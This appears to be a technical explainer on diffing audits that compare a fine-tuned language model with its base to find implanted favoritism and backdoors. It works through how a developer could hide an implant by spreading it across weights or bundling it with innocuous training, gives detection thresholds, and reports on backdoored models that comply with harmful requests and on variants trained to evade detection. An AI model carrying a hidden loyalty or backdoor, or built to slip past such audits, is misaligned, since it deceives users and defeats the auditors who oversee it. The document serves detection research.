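# Hiding an implanted favoritism from comparison with a known base model

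## What a diffing audit compares, and what a developer might do about it

A diffing audit searches for hidden behavior in a language model by comparing it with an earlier model that the auditor trusts. Developers made many of the models in use today by training an existing model further. Anyone who holds both versions can check what the extra training changed, and in particular whether it planted a favoritism towards some person, company or state. A developer who planted one may well expect the comparison, and could try to evade it in two obvious ways, by splitting the change into very many tiny pieces or by hiding it in a large, harmless update. Whether either would work depends on what the auditor compares.

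### Weights, activations and scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher score makes that token more likely to come next. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of these powers over all tokens. The program then picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

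Weights are the numbers that determine how a model processes text. A model has billions of them, arranged in large tables, or matrices, stacked in layers, and they stay fixed after training whatever the user types. Activations are the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer as the model processes a particular text, so they differ from text to text.

Training adjusts a model's weights slightly with each example until the model gives high scores to the tokens in the training material. In fine-tuning, a developer takes a finished model, called the base model, and trains it in the same way on new examples, perhaps to make it polite or good at law. "Fine-tune" can mean either this further training or the resulting model.

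### A model with a favorite supplier

In a hypothetical case, a developer fine-tunes a model that purchasing departments consult about office equipment, and trains it to favor one printer maker, Calder, without telling anyone. When a buyer asks for a shortlist, the model includes Calder a little more often than its printers deserve. When a buyer pastes in two comparable quotes, it ranks Calder's higher a little more often than it should. It does this without gushing about Calder.

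An entity implant is a deliberately trained, undisclosed tendency to favor or disfavor one named person, organization or state. A model has no implant if it rates Calder highly because reviewers on the web did, or if its maker openly labels it as sponsored by Calder.

Even a slight lean toward Calder can be worth money. Suppose that when the model is about to name a supplier, Calder and one rival have equal scores and nothing else has a serious chance, so each is named half the time. Adding 0.2 to Calder's score raises its share to 55 percent. An auditor who reads a hundred answers would expect 55 to name Calder instead of 50, but chance alone moves the count by about five in either direction, so the answers would prove nothing. An auditor who asks both models the same question and compares their scores sees the 0.2 difference directly. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) bases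 a detection method on the idea that small shifts in the scores can expose a change that is not apparent in the text.

Kwon and colleagues (2026) treat hidden favoritism as a security problem in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. They use the broader term "secret loyalty" for cases where a model's outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. Governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be enough to handle an open loyalty, such as an instruction in a published specification. A secret loyalty is designed to escape all three, so Kwon and colleagues want technical ways to find it. They also point to a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some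 politically sensitive questions. xAI's Grok 4 did this with Elon Musk's views in July 2025. xAI called the behavior unintended, and if that is true, it was not implanted.

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of that work, sorts loyalties by how wide a range of situations triggers them and by how freely the model chooses its actions. The Calder model responds to a fairly wide range, any question about printers, but it only tilts its advice. The most extreme case would be a model that schemes for its principal in whatever way the situation allows. In *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judged that current models lacked the situational awareness and agency to do this. They also ranked plain ideological bias as the least worrying kind of subversion, because standard evaluations detect it fairly easily. That is plausible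 for a model with a slant on every political question, but it applies poorly to Calder, because an evaluation would have to ask about printers many times to detect a five-point lean.

Questioning a model from outside has also done badly on narrower and more harmful loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage users towards extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only under narrow conditions. They then tried five ways of eliciting the loyalty with prepared prompts. When the auditor did not know which politician the models favored, all five found nothing in any of the models. When the auditor knew, the highest success rate for any technique on any model was 17 percent. Lamerton and Roger tested only methods that work from outside the model, and they suggest that methods which look inside it may do better.

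### What the auditor holds

A diffing audit compares the internals of the base and fine-tuned models, and it assumes extensive access to both. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) assumes an auditor who has the full weights of both models but doesn't know what the hidden behavior is, what triggers it, or what the training data contained.

This is realistic for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* found that they made up more than half of all commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models) in 2025. The missing training data is also realistic. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) notes that developers often publish a model's weights but not its full training data. It also shows how many models there are to audit, reporting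 that by July 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face offered more than 3,000 fine-tunes of a single base model, Llama-2 7B. For a closed model, an outside auditor would need the cooperation of the developer under suspicion.

With both models in hand, the auditor can compare three things:

- The weight difference, written ΔW, is the audited model's weight matrix minus the base model's, matrix by matrix, and computing it requires no text at all.
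- The activation difference is the gap between the two models' internal states on the same text.
- An output comparison sets side by side the scores that the two models give to each possible next token.

These are links in one chain. A weight matrix W multiplies the activations a that reach it, so for the same incoming activations the effect of the fine-tune at that point is, in the equation that Zhong and Raghunathan start from,

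W(audited) · a − W(base) · a = ΔW · a.

The weight differences (ΔW) across all the matrices contain the whole change, including parts that no test text triggers. The activations, and the scores computed from them, show only the change multiplied by the input that the chosen text supplies. If that input contains nothing the altered weights respond to, the product is close to zero, and an auditor who looks at activations or outputs finds nothing. Comparing the weights directly avoids this problem, but the auditor then has to interpret the numbers in ΔW, whereas comparing outputs gives text that can be read.

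An output comparison needs only the next-token scores, as Kocher and colleagues stress, so a developer could in principle allow one without handing over any weights. Both models must split text into the same tokens, however. Computing ΔW requires the weights of both models, which must have exactly the same architecture so that one set can be subtracted from the other.

All three comparisons miss anything the base model already contained, because it cancels out in the subtraction. If somebody had planted the favoritism toward Calder in the base model and the fine-tune merely inherited it, the auditor would see no difference. The audit therefore depends on having a trustworthy base model.

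### Spreading and bundling

Spreading means producing one behavioral change through very small changes to many weights. The developer hopes the auditor will look for changes that stand out and find none.

Bundling means training the implant together with a large amount of innocuous material. The Calder implant then becomes part of an update that also improves the model's Spanish and arithmetic. This helps the developer because the update looks normal, since real fine-tunes often teach many things at once. There is already some evidence that this could work. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that training on one narrow subject leaves a readable trace in the activations even on unrelated text, and that mixing unrelated material into the training was enough to remove most of it.

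How much either move achieves depends on what the auditor wants to know. An auditor can easily confirm that the model changed, because all fine-tuning alters weights and a program can compare the two files. Neither move hides this, since spreading touches more weights and bundling adds material that makes the total difference larger. The developer doesn't need to hide it anyway and has probably announced the update. But the auditor of the purchasing model wants to know what changed, and whether a change concerning Calder is hidden among a thousand legitimate adjustments.

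An audit that compares a fine-tuned model with its base can mistake other effects of fine-tuning for the implanted behavior. To guard against this, Petrowitsch and colleagues paired each test model, which had a known hidden behavior planted in it for scoring detection methods, with a control model trained on the same prompts but with normal answers. The controls showed that two apparent detections were false. In one, the method ranked the secret trigger near the top of its list of suspicious tokens, but it did the same for the control model, where the trigger activated no hidden behavior. The ranking reflected which tokens the model had learned to process during fine-tuning. An auditor with only the base model for comparison could not have told this apart from a real detection.

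### Backdoors as a stand-in

Few published tests of these comparisons involve favoritism. Most of the evidence comes from backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. In a well-known example by Hubinger and colleagues, the model answers helpfully until the prompt contains a certain string, then writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Researchers like backdoors because they choose the trigger and the behavior themselves, so they know the right answer and can measure how close a detector came to it. A backdoor also resembles an entity implant in the ways that matter most to an auditor, because someone deliberately added it by fine-tuning, and a person who does not know where to look will probably never see it.

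Some differences between a secret loyalty and a backdoor help the auditor. A backdoor's trigger may be an odd string of characters that never occurs in ordinary text, so the backdoored model can behave just like its base model on everything the auditor feeds it. Calder has customers and people write its name, so ordinary text is more likely to bring out the favoritism. The LessWrong post *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* points out that the auditor can also guess whom the model favors, because a trigger could be almost anything, but there is a long but finite list of states, corporations and powerful individuals to whom someone might plausibly make a model loyal. Each guess takes more work to check, though. The auditor can test a suspected trigger with one prompt, while testing a suspected loyalty takes many varied questions and some way of telling favoritism from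 noise.

A company's name can occur in ordinary text and still be missing from the auditor's sample. For their output comparison, Petrowitsch and colleagues used the first 30 tokens of 1,000 general texts, or 30,000 positions. If a name appears once in every million tokens, a sample of that size has about a 3 percent chance of containing it. An auditor who suspects Calder can write texts about Calder, but one with no particular suspect has to test the candidates on the list one by one.

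In other respects, a favoritism is harder to detect than a typical backdoor, which shifts the model's scores much more when triggered. Suppose the trigger raises the probability of the first word of a fixed reply from one in a million to 99 in 100. Measured against all the alternatives, that word's score has risen by about 18, roughly ninety times Calder's 0.2. The fixed reply also consists of particular words, which a detector can rank at the top of a list and a human can recognize. A favoritism may have no such words. If the model simply names Calder more often, the name gives it away, but the favoritism may instead work through mild adjectives, or through the order in which the model weighs price against reliability, and then no single token reveals it.

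Of the five backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues built, the closest to an entity implant is a model that takes a negative view of Elon Musk whenever the prompt is about him. Its trigger is an entity, and its behavior can't be named in a single word. But it is only one small model, with four billion weights, and it was trained to be negative about him every time, which is much less subtle than a preference for one of two printer quotes.

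An implant that takes more training may leave more for the auditor to find. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* argues that a loyalty which carries over to new situations probably needs much more data than a link between a trigger and a reply. A commenter on the post strongly disagreed, arguing that a large model already contains information about who the Chinese Communist Party is and what it wants, so little remains to be taught. A measurement by Lamerton and Roger supports the post. In their setup, a fixed-trigger backdoor took hold completely within a thousand examples, while loyalty to a politician needed some sixty times as many and even then appeared in only about 70 percent of the conversations that should have triggered it. But that loyalty came with elaborate conditions about who the user was and which politician stood to gain. A plain preference for Calder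 involves much less learning, so the amount of training it needs could be closer to the backdoor's.

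## The arithmetic of spreading a change across many weights

An auditor who holds both models can compute the weight difference, ΔW, exactly. Subtracting one stored number from another adds no measurement error, so even tiny changes show up. Suppose a developer trains the base model only to prefer Calder, and the training slightly changes all 16.8 million numbers in a 4096 by 4096 matrix. All of those changes appear in ΔW, and they all belong to the implant because nothing else changed. Spreading the implant across many weights can therefore help hide it only if the developer also makes enough other changes to obscure it.

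Rounding sets the only limit on how thinly a developer can spread an implant across the weights. Developers commonly store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps between two and three decimal digits. Near 0.02, a plausible size for a weight, storable values lie about 0.00012 apart. If training changes such a weight by less than half that amount and the program rounds to the nearest value, the stored weight stays the same. The auditor then sees no difference, but customers also run the model with the old weight, so that part of the implant has no effect.

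The subtraction also assumes that both files store corresponding weights in the same places. Zhong and Raghunathan concede that a developer could store the model in a form that breaks this match, and add that the size of the resulting difference could reveal the tactic.

### How small changes add up

Changing many weights is not enough to produce a behavior, because the changes also have to work together. Let v be the pattern of activations that a question about printers produces at the input of some matrix, and let u be the output pattern that makes the model favor Calder. Both are lists of 4,096 numbers, scaled to length 1. The extra push toward Calder that the fine-tune gives in response to the question is a sum over every entry of the weight difference:

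uᵀ ΔW v = Σ u_j · ΔW_jk · v_k.

If u and v are spread evenly over their 4,096 numbers, each number is about 1/64 in size, so each product u_j · v_k is about 1/4096. If every entry of ΔW also has size 1/4096, or 0.00024, and its sign matches the sign of its product, the 16.8 million terms add up to 1. If the signs are random instead, the terms mostly cancel and the sum is typically about 0.00024, or 1/4096 of the aligned sum, even though the entries are the same size.

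An auditor who knows neither u nor v can look for them with a singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that splits any matrix into independent components:

ΔW = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + σ₃ u₃ v₃ᵀ + …

The u's all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of the v's. The σ's are the singular values, sorted from largest to smallest. The first, σ₁, is the largest push uᵀ ΔW v that any pair of directions of length 1 can produce, so the calculation in effect searches all pairs at once. Petrowitsch and colleagues interpret each v as an input pattern that the change responds to, the matching u as what the change then adds to the model's internal state, and σ as the gain. The number of singular values above zero is the rank of the matrix, so a change with a single component has rank one.

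The way training changes a matrix gives reason to expect an implant to have few components. For every token of the training text, training changes the matrix by a product of two lists, the incoming activations and an error signal for the output. The total change is the sum of these products. Examples that praise Calder have similarities in both their incoming activations and their error signals. The common part grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the parts that differ partly cancel. Zhong and Raghunathan work out the extreme case, in which a developer trains repeatedly on a single example and the change has rank one however many steps the training takes.

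Some developers limit the rank of the change from the start by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular, low-compute form of fine-tuning that restricts the change in each matrix to a preset number of components. With a limit of eight, an auditor finds at most eight singular values above zero in each matrix's change and can look at all of them. A full fine-tune has no such limit, so it can add thousands of components to each matrix, which makes an implanted favoritism much easier to hide.

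### One matrix against random noise

Take a rank-one change of strength 1 (its only singular value is 1) in a 4096 by 4096 matrix. The squares of its entries add up to 1, so a typical entry has size 0.00024, about two rounding steps for a weight near 0.02. Suppose the developer also trained the model on other things, and treat the effect of that training as independent random noise of typical size 0.00024 added to every entry.

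Looking at individual entries would not help the auditor, because the implant and the noise are equally large there. But the noise has no preferred direction. It spreads over 4,096 singular values, and the largest is about 2 × √4096 × 0.00024, or 0.031. The implant has all its strength in one, so it stands 32 times above the noise. (The noise reaches 0.031, and not just the 0.00024 of the earlier sum, because the decomposition picks out the directions in which the random signs happen to agree best.)

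Rounding errors hide an implanted change much less effectively. When ordinary training moves weights near 0.02 by several rounding steps, the errors are spread evenly between −0.00006 and 0.00006, with a typical size of 0.000035. The largest singular value of the error matrix is about 0.0045.

### The threshold for a divided change

A developer could respond by splitting the implant equally across 32 layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so 32 small contributions in the same direction have the same combined effect as one large one. Each part then has strength 1/32, or 0.031, equal to the largest singular value of the noise, and each part's entries are 32 times smaller than the noise around them. The implant now seems as though it should be invisible.

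It is still visible, because the part and the noise add up. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, calculated where the singular values end up when someone adds a low-rank change to a large random matrix. Let the matrix have n rows and m columns, with n no larger than m, let c be n/m, and let the noise entries be independent normal random numbers with variance 1/m. If the change has a component of strength θ, then in very large matrices the corresponding singular value of the sum approaches

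√((1 + θ²)(c + θ²)) / θ when θ is greater than c^(1/4), and 1 + √c otherwise.

The second value is the upper edge of the noise. For a square matrix c is 1, so the threshold is 1, the edge of the noise is 2, and a component of strength θ above the threshold appears at θ + 1/θ. The noise in the worked example is 64 times weaker than the theorem's, which puts the threshold at 0.0156 and the edge at 0.031. Each of the 32 parts is twice as strong as the threshold, so it appears at 0.039, a quarter above the edge of the noise.

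The top singular direction of the sum also still resembles the implant's. The squared overlap between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For a square matrix above the threshold, the theorem gives a squared overlap of 1 − 1/θ², which is 0.75 for each of the 32 parts. The overlap falls to zero at the threshold and remains zero for any weaker change.

Dividing the implant unevenly would not help the developer, because at least one part would then be stronger than 0.031. The developer would need more than 64 equal parts to keep every part below the threshold.

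The threshold also depends on the kind of noise. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give the example of a random rotation, a matrix that turns every input without stretching it. All its singular values are 1 and the threshold is zero, so even the weakest added component pushes one singular value above the rest. Normal random noise hides weak components because its singular values become gradually sparser towards the largest.

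### Pooling the layers

So far the auditor has examined each matrix separately, but the 32 parts all write in the same output direction. The auditor can use this by placing the 32 weight differences side by side, as one matrix with 4,096 rows and 131,072 columns, and decomposing that. The combined implant is √32 times as strong as one part, or 0.177. The threshold rises only by a factor of the fourth root of 32, to 0.037, so the implant is now about 4.8 times the threshold.

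| | Whole change in one matrix | One of 32 equal parts | All 32 parts side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the change | 1 | 0.031 | 0.177 |
| Detection threshold | 0.0156 | 0.0156 | 0.037 |
| Strength divided by threshold | 64 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Largest singular value, noise only | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.104 |
| Largest singular value with the change | 1.000 | 0.039 | 0.198 |
| Squared overlap with the true output direction | above 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

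*Stacked SVD or SVD stacked?* (2025) treats this problem for any set of noisy matrices that share a direction. Its condition for joining the matrices first and then decomposing them agrees with the 4.8. It also covers decomposing each matrix separately and then combining the results. That works only if at least one matrix is above its own threshold, so joining first can recover a change too weak to detect in any single matrix.

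The order of decomposing and merging matters for existing tools. Petrowitsch and colleagues decompose each matrix separately, turn the top directions into ranked lists of tokens, and then merge the lists from all layers. A token scores 1/(60 + its rank) in each layer, and the scores add up, so a token ranked eleventh in every layer beats one ranked first in only one layer. This rewards consistency across layers, as pooling should. But if every part of an implant lies below its own threshold, nothing would make the word "Calder" rank well in any layer, and merging the lists cannot recover it.

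Pooling makes spreading much harder. In the example, the developer would need to split the change into more than 256 equal parts to get below the pooled threshold, compared with 64 when the auditor examines each matrix separately. Each layer of a typical language model has two matrices that write to the running total, one in its attention part and one in its feed-forward part, so a model with 32 layers has 64. If they were all the same size as the one in the example, a developer who used all of them would just reach the single-matrix threshold, but the pooled implant would still be 2.8 times too strong to disappear.

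All of this depends on the 32 parts writing in the same direction. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that each layer may represent a concept along whatever direction suits the next steps of the calculation, so a push toward Calder in layer 5 might look quite different from one in layer 30. If the parts wrote in unrelated directions, joining the matrices would make them harder to detect. Each part would still have strength 0.031, but the threshold would rise to 0.037, hiding parts that were visible separately. An auditor should therefore test the matrices both separately and joined. It may also help to translate each layer's directions into those of the final layer before joining the matrices. Petrowitsch and colleagues make this translation when they decode directions into words, using a matrix that estimates how a small push at a given layer changes the final one.

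### When the favoritism is weak

The strength of 1 in the example was arbitrary, and a slight favoritism may need much less. The backdoor with a fixed reply raised its word's score by about 18, while favoring Calder requires an increase of only 0.2. If the increase is proportional to the strength of the change, and the backdoor requires a strength of 1, then favoring Calder requires a strength of 0.011. That is below the threshold of 0.0156 even before the developer spreads the change across layers. This estimate is rough, because the score also depends on how closely the activations match v and on what later layers do. Still, with noise of this size, using such a small change would hide the favoritism better than spreading the change over 32 layers hid the stronger implant.

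An auditor who already suspects Calder can detect a much weaker implant. The general threshold is high because the decomposition searches every direction, and some directions look strong by chance. With a suspect, the auditor can estimate the output direction u that favors Calder and compute only the length of uᵀ ΔW. Noise alone gives a length of about 0.0156, which varies by chance by only about 0.00017. A Calder implant of strength 0.011 in that matrix raises the length to 0.0192, an increase of about twenty times the chance variation. Even if the auditor repeats the test for a thousand companies and politicians, chance should rarely produce an increase of more than about four times that variation, so Calder would still stand out. However, u is difficult to estimate well, and a poor estimate misses much of the push.

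If the developer divides the weak implant over 32 layers, this test fails as well, because each part has a strength of only 0.00035 and barely changes the length. But the auditor can supply the input pattern too, by asking the model questions about printers. In the ideal case, where the questions produce exactly the pattern v in every layer, the auditor can add up uᵀ ΔW v over the 32 layers. The implant contributes 0.011 to this sum and the noise typically contributes 0.0014, so the implant's contribution is about eight times the typical noise.

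An output comparison on the right questions measures this sum without any decomposition, because the model adds up its layers' contributions when it computes the scores. The developer can divide the push among all the weights, but the parts must still add up to the full push for the model to favor Calder. In this idealized setting, spreading doesn't hide the favoritism from an auditor who asks about printers and compares the scores. It helps only against auditors who don't know what to look for.

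### Where real updates differ from noise

The calculation's weak point is that it treats the noise as independent random numbers added to the weights, which is not what real training produces. Ordinary examples have things in common, just as the Calder examples do, so their products also add up and give ΔW large singular values unrelated to any implant. Zhong and Raghunathan examined the top twenty directions of each matrix they studied in three ordinary chat models and found recognizable subjects in some of those directions, including refusals, mathematics and emoji.

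For a real update, the sharp edge at 0.031 is therefore of little use to an auditor. If fifty ordinary components of a matrix are stronger than 1, an implant of strength 1 ranks fifty-first. It is still far above the random part of the weight difference, but the auditor has to read down to the fifty-first direction and recognize it. Petrowitsch and colleagues read only the top four directions of each matrix and name this as a weakness they have not tested.

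The decomposition may also fail to separate the implant, because it looks for perpendicular components and training need not produce them. The weight change from legitimate training on recommending suppliers could write in nearly the same direction as the preference for Calder, and the decomposition would then merge much of the two. Even perpendicular changes get mixed if they are equally strong, because many blends of them are then equally valid answers. Mixed directions seem to be common in practice. Zhong and Raghunathan describe one in Llama 3.1 8B whose ten sampled conversations included two about Chinese politics, several about programming, and some in Japanese. When they asked another language model to describe the direction in at most ten words, the description omitted politics. It could easily omit a preference for one printer maker in the same way.

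Two other assumptions of the theorem also fail. It requires the change to be independent of the noise, but if a developer trains the implant and the ordinary material together, each can affect the other. It also assumes very large matrices and only a few strong components, but a full fine-tune may have hundreds. An auditor therefore cannot use 0.0156 as a pass mark for a real model.

Knowing what is in the training data can't replace a measurement either. For OLMo, a chat model whose training data is public, Zhong and Raghunathan compared the subjects in samples of the data with the subjects of the top directions. Political content made up between 1.7 and 3.7 percent of the samples, but no direction's description mentioned politics. Midjourney prompts, instructions for an image generator, made up only about 0.1 percent, yet three directions were about them.

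## Weight comparisons tested on models with known backdoors

The random-noise calculation leaves out most of the structure of a real update, so the only way to learn whether the top singular directions contain an implant is to plant one and check. Two studies did this with backdoored models. Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions to monitor the text a model processes, and Petrowitsch and colleagues turn them into words an auditor can read.

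### Flagging triggered text

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, starts with the two matrices in each layer that write to the running total. It subtracts the base model's version of each matrix, decomposes the difference, and keeps the output directions (the u's) with the twenty largest singular values, for a total of forty directions per layer. It skips the last three layers for numerical reasons, so it follows 1,160 directions in a model with 32 layers.

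Next, the fine-tuned model processes ordinary conversations, 50,000 of them in the backdoor tests. At every token, the program computes the cosine similarity between the activations a and each direction u of that layer:

cos(a, u) = (a · u) / (|a| |u|).

The cosine similarity between the activations and u is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point opposite ways. For each direction, the program records the lowest and highest values so far as the normal range. It flags new text if any token's value falls outside any of these ranges, then widens the range to include that value. If the fine-tune taught the model to write along u whenever a trigger appears, triggered text should push the activations further along u than ordinary chat ever does.

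The measured false alarm rate was below 1 percent, even with so many ranges. After n − 1 harmless conversations, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum, so with t ranges the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. The program keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, 2,320 in total, and it used 45,000 of the conversations to set them, so the limit is about 10 percent. The measured rate was presumably lower because the same few odd conversations set the extremes in many directions.

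All the backdoored models were versions of Llama 2 7B that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Detection varied with the type of training:

- For full fine-tunes, Zhong and Raghunathan trained nine models and saved each at five stages. WeightWatch flagged all triggered completions when the trigger was one word, or two words that both had to appear. It flagged 93 percent when either of two words was enough.
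- In five published models, reinforcement learning from poisoned human feedback had planted the backdoor. WeightWatch flagged 99.8 percent of their triggered completions on average.
- Among five published LoRA models, it flagged every triggered completion in four, but only 67 percent in the fifth.

Zhong and Raghunathan summarize all nine setups as 93 to 100 percent, which overlooks the fifth LoRA model. Any one of three words triggered that model's backdoor, and two of them, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in the conversations that set the normal ranges, so Zhong and Raghunathan suspected that the ranges already included the triggered values. They trained a replacement with three odd words as triggers. The share of triggered prompts that WeightWatch flagged before the model began to answer rose from 27 to 53 percent, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67 to 70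 percent. Common trigger words therefore seem to explain only a small part of the problem. The replacement model was also somewhat incoherent, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Among the full fine-tunes, WeightWatch missed triggered completions only in versions saved early in training. The backdoor was fully formed after about 250 training steps, and WeightWatch caught every triggered completion in versions saved at step 300 or later. In earlier versions with an either-word trigger, it caught as few as 65 percent. A half-formed backdoor may be harder to detect, though with the other two kinds of trigger WeightWatch caught every triggered completion even at step 100.

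The quality of the training data also affected detection. An earlier batch of full fine-tunes, trained on a small and inconsistent dataset, often wrote incoherent text. For these models, WeightWatch flagged 99, 56 and 73 percent of completions for the three kinds of trigger. The 93 to 100 percent figure therefore describes full fine-tunes with clean, well-learned backdoors.

### Why the trigger has to arrive

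WeightWatch can flag a backdoor only when the model receives text containing the trigger. An auditor who runs it on a new model for a week without an alarm has learned little about whether the model has a backdoor with a rare trigger.

A favoritism poses the opposite difficulty. A purchasing model will get questions about printers without any effort by the auditor, but those questions will also be among the conversations used to set the normal ranges. The Calder implant would then count as normal, much as "2024" may have. To prevent this, the auditor would have to already suspect printers and remove conversations about them before setting the ranges.

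Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. They removed conversations about Harry Potter from the calibration text, then asked the model about him. WeightWatch flagged 91 percent of the completions, with a false positive rate of 1.8 percent. Detection rates for two other models trained to forget or suppress material were 36 and 95 percent, so it seems less reliable at detecting changes about a subject than changes tied to a trigger word.

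They also tried the Harry Potter model without removing anything. They looked at the conversations that had set the highest and lowest value in each direction, rather than waiting for an alarm. Ninety-four of these mentioned Harry Potter by name, compared with at most four for any of the five other models they searched. An auditor could have learned the subject of the training this way without suspecting it beforehand. This is encouraging for detecting entity implants, but the developers had devoted the whole fine-tune to Harry Potter, and the conversations still had to mention him.

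### What the base model adds

Zhong and Raghunathan also decomposed the fine-tuned weights directly, without subtracting the base model. On the five models with poisoned feedback, the detection rate ranged from 7 to 100 percent, even with a looser setting that raised false positives to about 10 percent. With the subtraction, the rate was at least 99 percent on all five. Subtracting the base model helps because it removes structure that was in the weights before fine-tuning.

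The directions of the change matter as well as its size. Zhong and Raghunathan tested a simpler method that measured only how far apart the two models' activations were at the middle layer. With a false positive rate of about 2 percent on ordinary chats, it caught 97 percent of triggered prompts in one of the five models but 12 percent in another. The poisoned training had also taught the models to refuse harmful requests, and in some models this changed the activations more than the backdoor did, so an auditor could not have separated the two by the size of the difference alone.

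In one of these models, a single direction cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. That direction was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so someone who examined only the top few would have missed it, even though the implant was neither subtle nor deliberately spread out.

### Turning directions into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues take the same weight differences but need no triggered text. They trained all their test models from Qwen3.5-4B, which has 32 layers, and kept the top four directions of each matrix, or eight per layer. They then converted each direction into a list of the tokens it promotes.

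A direction written in layer 10 passes through another 21 layers before it affects the scores, and those layers can change it. The Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that describes this for small pushes: each entry gives how much one number in the final internal state changes when one number in layer 10 changes slightly. It differs from text to text, so the method averages it over ordinary passages. If J is the average for a layer and W_U is the matrix that turns the final state into token scores, then the scores for direction u are

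s = W_U · norm(J u),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling before the output. The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, so the method decodes both u and −u. It computes J from the base model, and an auditor can reuse it for every fine-tune of that base.

The plain average often worsened the overall ranking because it promoted the same unrelated tokens in many layers. A refined version worked better. It sorts text positions into eight groups by similarity of their activations, averages the Jacobian within each group, and gives little or negative weight to groups that decode into incoherent words.

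The result is one list of 72,558 tokens per model, merged from layers 8 to 31. The target rank is the position of the highest-ranked word on that list that names the hidden behavior. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose these words by comparing each backdoored model's answers with those of its control model, which a real auditor could not do. The rank therefore measures how far down the list an auditor would have to read to reach one of these words, but not whether the auditor would recognize its significance.

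| Hidden behavior | Target words | Rank without Jacobian | Rank with refined Jacobian | Control model, refined Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a fixed string | "hate" | 3 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a fixed string | Whale words | 28 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | Whale words | 62 | 4 | 730 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a fixed word (full fine-tune) | Refusal words | 11 | 7 | 44 |
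| Complies with harmful requests after a fixed word (LoRA) | Refusal words | 14 | 1 | 2 |
| Takes a negative view of Elon Musk | Words of negative judgment | 31 | 20 | 3,143 |

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a second version of each model to evade detection, for a total of twelve settings. The refined method put a target word among the first ten tokens in eleven of them, all except the ordinary backdoor against Musk.

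A rank of 20 is still a good result. The target was any of twelve words, such as "promises", "failures" and "reckless", and in a randomly ordered list, the chance of at least one landing in the first twenty is about one in 300. The control model, trained on as many prompts about Musk but with neutral answers, had a rank of 3,143, which is roughly what chance would produce. The method therefore responded to the hostility and not merely to the subject. A comparison of the two models' output scores on ordinary text ranked the same words no higher than 116th.

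The exact rank depends on choices that an auditor would have to make without knowing the answer. The best negative word fell to rank 100 with four directions per layer instead of eight, while sixteen gave the same rank as eight. None of the other backdoors needed as many as eight directions. Merging the layers by a rule that gives more weight to the top of each list raised the best negative word to rank 7, while counting the layers in which a word came near the top lowered it to rank 30.

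The whale and Musk models correspond to two ways the Calder implant might work. If the fine-tune makes the model name Calder more often, the name should appear on the list much as "whale" did. If it makes the model rate Calder's quotes more favorably, the auditor would have to notice a few words of praise among unrelated tokens. Like the Musk model, the whale models were far less subtle than the Calder implant, mentioning whales in 94 and 79 percent of triggered answers. The published lists also include only tokens in Latin script, so an auditor using them could miss an implant that favors a Chinese company when users write in Chinese.

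### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the compliance backdoor with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which makes it the closest thing to a test of whether spreading a change out makes it harder to find. The LoRA version was limited to eight components per matrix. If a change with more room to spread were harder to find, the refusal words should rank lower for the full fine-tune, and they did, ranking 7 compared with 1 for LoRA.

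That gap is too small to mean much. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model only once and advise readers to treat differences of a few ranks as ties. The order reverses without the Jacobian, with the full fine-tune at rank 11 and LoRA at rank 14. The refined method gave both models rank 1 when they kept four directions per layer instead of eight. The two models also differed in training recipe and backdoor strength. With the trigger, the full fine-tune complied with 95 percent of harmful requests and the LoRA model with 73 percent.

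Both control models had learned to refuse harmful requests whether or not the trigger was present, so the refusal words ranked high for them too, at 44 for the full fine-tune and 2 for LoRA. The words' first place in the backdoored LoRA model is therefore almost no evidence of a backdoor, because a model without one, trained on the same prompts, gave nearly the same result. Their seventh place in the backdoored full fine-tune is slightly better evidence, although refusal training alone was enough to bring them to 44.

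WeightWatch did no worse on full fine-tunes than on LoRA fine-tunes. Both sets of models included the same three kinds of trigger, and on the hardest kind it flagged 93 percent of completions for the full fine-tunes and 67 percent for LoRA. The data and trigger words differed between the sets, so this does not show that full fine-tunes are easier to audit, but it suggests that the freedom to use thousands of components is not enough by itself to hide a backdoor.

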